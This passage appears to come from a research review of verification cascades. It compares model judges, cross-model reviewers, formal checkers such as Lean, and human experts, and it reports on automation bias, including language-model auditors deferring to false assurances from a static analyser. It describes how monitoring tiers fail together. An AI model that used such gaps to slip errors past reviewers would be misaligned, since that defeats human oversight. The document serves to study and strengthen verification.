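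Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). A vote, router or cascade that returns one of these models' answers could therefore be right on at most 94.8% of the problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted a joint failure rate of only about 2%. With only 17 joint failures observed, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

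These models solved problems rather than judging solutions, but the same limit applies to verifiers. If every verifier in a cascade accepts a wrong claim, no rule for combining their verdicts will reject it. Users should therefore count how many wrong claims in a labelled sample pass every tier, rather than inferring the number from the correlations.

### A second model as reviewer

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a second model finds errors that the first one misses. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work, including programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed the work in a new session, as did GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models.

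| Reviews | Planted errors found, of 150 |
|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 |
| Two by Claude | 64 |
| One by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 | 85 |

A review by a different model found 29 errors that Claude had missed, while a second review by Claude found only eight more. On average, 52–62% of the errors found by either of two reviews were found by both when the same model did both reviews, compared with 37–46% when Claude did one and a different model did the other. In a cascade where both reviewers must accept, the 65 errors that neither Claude nor GPT-5.4 found would still get through. If their misses had been independent, about 54 errors would have got through.

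The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from its being a different model. On the 29 pieces with complete results, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance. The results also varied a lot from run to run, with three separate reviews by Claude finding 56, 37 and 29 errors. A program matched reported problems to planted errors, and nobody checked its output by hand.

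The choice of second reviewer mattered too. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the three outside models, did no better on its own than Claude reviewing its own work. Most of the problems that Claude and GPT-5.4 reported didn't match any planted error. Some may have been real flaws that were already there, but an author would have to check them all.

### Whether a formal checker or an expert adds independence

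Han recommends making verifiers less alike by changing the model family, the kind of check or the source of evidence. The measurements above suggest that changing the model family often isn't enough. A formal checker or a database differs more from a model judge than another model does, because its verdict doesn't depend on whether a claim sounds plausible.

Kim and colleagues, who built the citation benchmark HALLMARK, provide some evidence for this. The model Claude Sonnet 4.6, working alone without search tools, caught 91.6% of bad citations and wrongly flagged 16.1% of good ones. Putting their rule-based database checker first improved these figures to 99.0% and 3.7%. But the team developed the checker alongside the benchmark, and most of the improvement could come from the checker being more accurate than the model on these citations. The comparison doesn't show how much comes from the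 checker and the model making different mistakes.

A proof checker is the clearest case of an independent verifier. Suppose every model judge in a cascade has accepted the same 100 false theorems. If the formal statements are faithful, Lean will reject every attempted proof, however convincing the written argument is. Lean's false acceptance rate on these theorems is close to zero, while the judges' rate is 100%, so adding Lean catches errors that any number of additional judges would miss.

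The formal tier can miss translation errors, because any sound kernel will accept a valid proof of a mistranslated statement. If the model that wrote the theorem also translates it and compares the two statements, it may misread a condition the same way each time, so the comparison isn't an independent check, even though the proof check is. A different model or a person should therefore compare the statements, preferably starting from the definitions instead of the first model's explanation.

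Experts seem to make more varied mistakes than models. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, while nine models provide 2.2 to 2.5 on the same questions. This comparison favours the humans, because the majority of annotators defined the right answers. It also covers only quick judgments about pairs of sentences, not the review of a long proof.

Even annotators who are independent of each other may miss the same things as a model. Kohli found that the models disagreed more on pairs where people disagreed more, with a correlation of 0.30, so some claims are evidently hard for both. None of these studies measured how often experts miss wrong claims that a model judge has already accepted, which is the rate needed to calculate a cascade's overall error.

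How often experts miss the wrong claims that fooled the judges could greatly affect how many get through. Suppose two similar judges have both accepted 30 of 500 wrong claims, and the experts miss 10% of wrong claims in general. Three will get through if the experts also miss 10% of those 30, but 12 will if they miss 40%. An expert who only rereads the text may well miss what the judges missed, while one who reruns the analysis or works out a small case by hand has evidence the judges lacked. Even then, the expert's errors will be independent of the judges' only if the expert decides without seeing their verdicts.

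## When a later verifier defers to an earlier one

Suppose a model judge marks the citation in the scheduling report as "supported", and a specialist who can see that verdict then checks the citation. The specialist may read the older paper less carefully than usual, or drop a doubt because the judge raised none. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It leads to errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem that the aid didn't flag. For example, if the judge lists two doubtful steps in a proof and the specialist checks only those, missing a mistake in another step is an error of omission.

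### Telling deference from justified reliance

Following advice can be reasonable, rather than a bias, when the goal is the best single answer. Someone who is right 80% of the time will usually do better by following a system that is right 95% of the time, even though this means repeating some of its mistakes. In a cascade, however, a second verifier who always follows the first accepts everything the first accepted, so the user pays for a second check that catches none of the first one's mistakes.

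People can also give the same wrong answer as an AI without having seen the AI's answer, because the case is hard. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an October 2026 simulation with radiology residents, classifies a response as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. That count includes residents who would have made the same mistake alone. To separate deference from shared error, an experiment needs to measure how often people make the AI's mistake when they can't see its advice.

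*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compares doctors' diagnoses with and without sight of a diagnostic assistant's suggestions. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. The assistant ran in every consultation, but whether the doctor saw its suggestions was random. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. More than two-thirds of the apparent deference was therefore shared error. The remaining 17 percentage points are the estimate of deference, but with so few consultations they could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09).

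The assistant still helped overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The cases were deliberately difficult, the unassisted doctors couldn't look anything up, and the company that makes the assistant took part in the study.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology found much larger effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

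| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment did not include readings without suggestions, so the radiologists might not have reached 80% by themselves. The drop combines the harm of wrong suggestions with the benefit of right ones. Sánchez also points out that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use produce, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings.

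*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave an "unremarkable" rating in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Experience seems to have protected these readers better than it protected the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, but with only about three readers in each group, the difference could be due to individual readers.

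Errors of omission can be just as serious. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes an eye-tracking study of mammogram readers that Adnan Taib's group at the University of Nottingham published in July 2026. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service each examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Sánchez considers the result preliminary because the study was small and its cases contained an unusually large share of AI errors.

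A reader who trusts an aid may also finish sooner. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the mean time for two readings of an examination from 21 seconds to 13. Readers missed somewhat more cancers (sensitivity fell by 7%) but raised far fewer false alarms (specificity rose by 28%). Whether the overall result is worse depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

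Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by a language model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a language model's advice. For one group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately than the other doctors. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

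The problem also arises when the earlier verifier is human. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. A second referee may therefore be as vulnerable to errors in the first referee's report as to errors in a model judge's verdict.

### How deference weakens a two-tier check

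Suppose again that 500 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and that a model judge accepts 50 of the wrong claims and 475 of the right ones. An expert reviews the 525 accepted claims. Working alone, this expert would accept 20% of the wrong claims and reject 10% of the right ones. If the expert sees that the judge accepted each claim, some of the intended rejections will turn into acceptances. Let *d* be the share that do. The expert's false acceptance rate then rises from *a* to

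*a* + *d*(1 − *a*)

The table assumes that *d* is the same for right and wrong claims.

| Intended rejections that the expert drops (*d*) | Wrong claims accepted | Right claims rejected by the expert | Expert's errors | False acceptance rate of both tiers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 48 | 58 | 2% |
| 25% | 20 | 36 | 56 | 4% |
| 50% | 30 | 24 | 54 | 6% |
| 100% | 50 | 0 | 50 | 10% |

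An expert who drops a quarter of the intended rejections lets twice as many wrong claims through, and one who drops all of them has no effect. Yet the expert's total number of errors falls as deference rises, because about 90% of the claims that reach the expert are right, so agreeing with the judge is usually correct. This deference would therefore look like an improvement in a study that measured only accuracy.

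Solving the same formula for *d* gives a rough value for experiments that measured error rates with and without aid. In Cusacovich and colleagues' simulation, doctors who couldn't see the wrong suggestion avoided it in 61.2% of consultations. The rate was 17 percentage points lower when doctors could see it, so *d* is about 28%. In the eye-tracking study, *d* is about 45% for cancers that the AI missed. In the aneurysm study, it is 63% for inexperienced readers, 22% for moderately experienced ones and zero for very experienced ones. These tasks are very different from refereeing a proof, but the results suggest that the middle rows of the table are realistic.

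### People who check an AI's answers

The doctors were making diagnoses with an AI's help, whereas an expert in a cascade is more like someone whose only task is to decide whether an AI's answer is right.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation bias*, 2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The researchers told them that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions.

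Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that their confidence rose whenever they found support for any part of the AI's argument. Offering some participants $15 for each correct answer didn't prevent this.

Participants who checked GPT-4's answers ended up right on 74% of the questions. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, and this group scored 73%. Accepting every AI answer would have scored 75%. Ten other people who never saw the AI's answers also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them, at about 90% and 88%, beat all 106 participants in the main study, and two others did worse than almost everyone. The AI's answers may have held good researchers back, but this group was small and not randomly chosen,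 so confirming that would require a proper test.

GPT-4 is now an old model. A newer one would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to find in 20 minutes.

Experts who formed their own view first were much harder to mislead. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's score and reasons for each quality, recorded how far they agreed and could change their own score. The researchers had secretly replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points away. For 26 of these planted errors, the video alone was enough to show that the score was wrong.

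The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They changed their own scores for 21% of the planted errors and 17% of the correct AI scores. Only about one in six of the changes after a planted error moved towards the error and away from the reference score.

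Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI output without revising their rating. For planted errors, this is mostly the right response, since an expert whose first score was sound has no reason to change it after noticing the AI's mistake. Reluctance to revise is a drawback when the AI is right and the expert is wrong. On the unaltered scores, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's comments, but a researcher who had read those comments set the reference scores. Measured against the experts' own blind scores, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points. No group scored the videos twice without AI, so part of the gain may come from practice.

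### Models that trust a tool

A language model acting as the later verifier can also defer to an earlier one. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested language models that audit computer code for security flaws using a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The analyser's notes record, for example, whether the code checks that a number is in range before using it. Liu and Gao gave the models true notes about some functions and false notes about the same operations in those functions. False assurances listed a missing check as present, and false alarms listed an existing check as missing. The models could have refuted either by reading the code.

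False assurances reduced accuracy more than false alarms did. The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions when the notes were true and 64% when they contained false assurances. In a replication on seven newer models, four found significantly fewer flaws, with losses of 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. For deepseek-chat, they raised the share of sound functions it cleared from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

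The models' written answers suggest why. During audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it directly to check each note, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could usually recognize a false assurance when asked to check it, but it often didn't check during an audit. A note that something is missing gives a model more reason to search than a note that something is present. But another model, qwen-plus, disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms.

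When every tier must accept a claim, the only verdicts that reach a later tier are assurances that the claim is correct. These models were less likely to check assurances than any other kind of message.

### Recording a verdict before seeing the earlier one

An expert could write down a verdict before seeing the model judge's, then decide whether to change it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* recommends this for radiology, with readers first working unaided and recording what they thought. Liu and Gao cite earlier research in which making people decide before seeing an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. The EduPanel experts, who had all scored the videos first, were rarely misled, but the study had no comparison group that skipped that step.

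Other studies show that the step isn't enough by itself. Recchia and colleagues' participants also recorded an estimate before they saw GPT-4's answer, but still became more confident in its mistakes. They knew little about the subjects, so their first estimates were probably easy to give up. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 doctors each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases, first alone, then with a language model's ten suggestions, and finally with its reasoning. The less experienced doctors improved overall, but when the model's list left out the right diagnosis, the doctors often failed to improve or got worse.

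The step did little for language models. When deepseek-chat audited each function before seeing the notes, its detection of flaws under false assurances rose by only five points. It did make better use of true notes, which had barely helped it before.

An expert's first verdict is useful even when it doesn't stop the expert from changing their mind. It records what the expert thought independently, and it lets the person running the cascade count every change made after the judge's verdict appears. If experts often switch from "wrong" to "right" and seldom the other way, a sample of those switches is worth rechecking.

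### Hiding the earlier verdict

Hiding an earlier verdict from an expert prevents deference, but it also withholds information that might help. One of Dong and colleagues' videos about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, places the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, so the error would have gone uncorrected if the AI judge's comment pointing it out had stayed hidden.

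The expert may also be able to guess a hidden verdict, and Recchia and colleagues warn that people who can guess what an AI concluded may be biased before they begin. An expert who knows that only accepted claims arrive can infer the judge's verdict. Mixing in some claims that the judge rejected would make the verdict harder to guess, much as the court-ordered audit of document searches mixed documents from several sources. But the expert would then spend time on claims that the judge may already have rejected correctly.

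The method also relies on experts who can still work without the aid. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who look for growths in the bowel. In procedures without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before their hospitals introduced AI detection, and in 22.4% during the three months afterwards. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients.

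Liu and Gao tried removing every assurance from the analyser's notes. Detection didn't improve where the assurances were false, probably because the false assurances had replaced genuine warnings, and removing them didn't restore the warnings. Where the notes were true, the share of flaws the models found fell by ten percentage points. Removing unreliable information helps only if the verifier then does the checking that the information was meant to replace.

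### Showing evidence instead of a conclusion

A model judge could show the expert the passage it relied on and let the expert draw the conclusion. Many systems instead show the judge's conclusion with an explanation, which is easier to agree with than to check.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared three ways of presenting GPT-4's advice. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to one of these formats or to no AI, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and a scan.

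| What the radiologists saw | AI's diagnoses that were right | Gain over no AI, in percentage points | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors spot the AI's errors. Their data support this only weakly, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so the radiologists who saw its reasoning received better advice. On cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in all three formats, radiologists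 scored 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone. The reasoning had no significant advantage on these cases.

More worryingly, when the AI gave a ranked list, radiologists followed its first entry in most of the cases where that entry was wrong, even though a list of alternatives might seem to encourage an open mind. The AI made its mistakes on different cases in each format, so the cases themselves may explain some of the difference between formats.

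Showing people arguments for both sides may work better than explaining one answer. In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people each discuss four difficult questions with an older language model. Half of them first read the model's best argument for each of the two answers. Overall accuracy was about the same in both groups, but those who had read both arguments did better on the questions that the model got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis, so the result needs to be replicated.

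*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check, and that explanations don't reliably reduce deference. Evidence therefore seems most likely to help when it makes checking easier than starting again. For the citation in the scheduling report, that could mean showing the specialist the lemma and the report's sentence side by side, with the conditions of each listed. An essay on why the citation is correct would take nearly as long to check as the older paper.

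Showing models evidence helped only when somebody had already used it. Printing the contradicting line of code next to a false assurance made no difference. Prompt instructions were also unreliable. Presenting assurances as claims that still needed checking raised detection from 64% to 82% on the functions Liu and Gao first tried, but only from 38% to 45% on new ones, and that smaller gain could be due to chance.

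A separate check worked better. One model call compared each note with the code, and the audit then received the confirmed notes and a list of the refuted ones. In a test on functions that Liu and Gao hadn't used before, deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. For qwen-plus it rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. Telling the auditor that a note was false seemed to work better than silently removing it. The method doubles the number of calls.

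### Inserting known errors

Planting claims known to be wrong can keep experts alert when real errors are rare, and it can also measure deference. If the judge's display marks a planted claim as correct, the expert's response shows whether the expert is still checking. Dong and colleagues planted scores in this way and found that experts missed most of the smaller errors.

Planted errors may also reduce deference, but this is much less certain. Dong and colleagues gave them to all their experts, so there is no comparison group. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to build trust, so early mistakes would plausibly have made the radiologists more careful, but the researchers didn't test the opposite order.

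Too many planted errors could make experts distrust correct advice. The planted errors also need to resemble the judge's real mistakes. If the judge mostly overlooks missing conditions, a fabricated citation would be a poor test, because a specialist could catch every fabrication and still accept the judge's verdict when a condition is missing. Claims that the judge is confirmed to have wrongly accepted would make better tests. Experts should learn afterwards which claims were tests, so that none of those claims ends up in the accepted results.

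### Assigning the case instead of giving advice

People can also give an AI's advice too little weight. This may partly explain why GPT-4 alone outscored the doctors using it in the trial of open-ended diagnosis, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted a first impression, or written poor prompts, though the trial tested neither explanation. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

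In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The predictions didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and treated the two as independent although both came largely from the same image.

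Treating two verifiers' agreement as independent evidence when both relied on the same information can make people too confident. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds, sees a shadow and puts the chance of pneumonia at 70%. The AI also says 70%. If the two judgments were independent, the combined odds would be (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, and the chance of pneumonia would be 84%. If the AI is reacting to the same shadow, the chance should stay close to 70%. An expert who agrees with a model judge about a proof can make the same mistake if both relied on the same paragraph.

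Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, unless radiologists can overcome these biases, it is usually best to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI advice. They derived this from the experiment's data and didn't test it in practice. It also isn't a general rule, since radiologists with AI support found more cancers in the Swedish screening trial.

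The result suggests that a judge should either settle a claim or escalate it to an expert without a verdict. A low-confidence verdict is worth little, but the expert may still follow it. The judge can pass on the material it found, such as the relevant passage of the older paper, and withhold its verdict until the expert has decided. If the two disagree, a second expert can review the claim without seeing either verdict.
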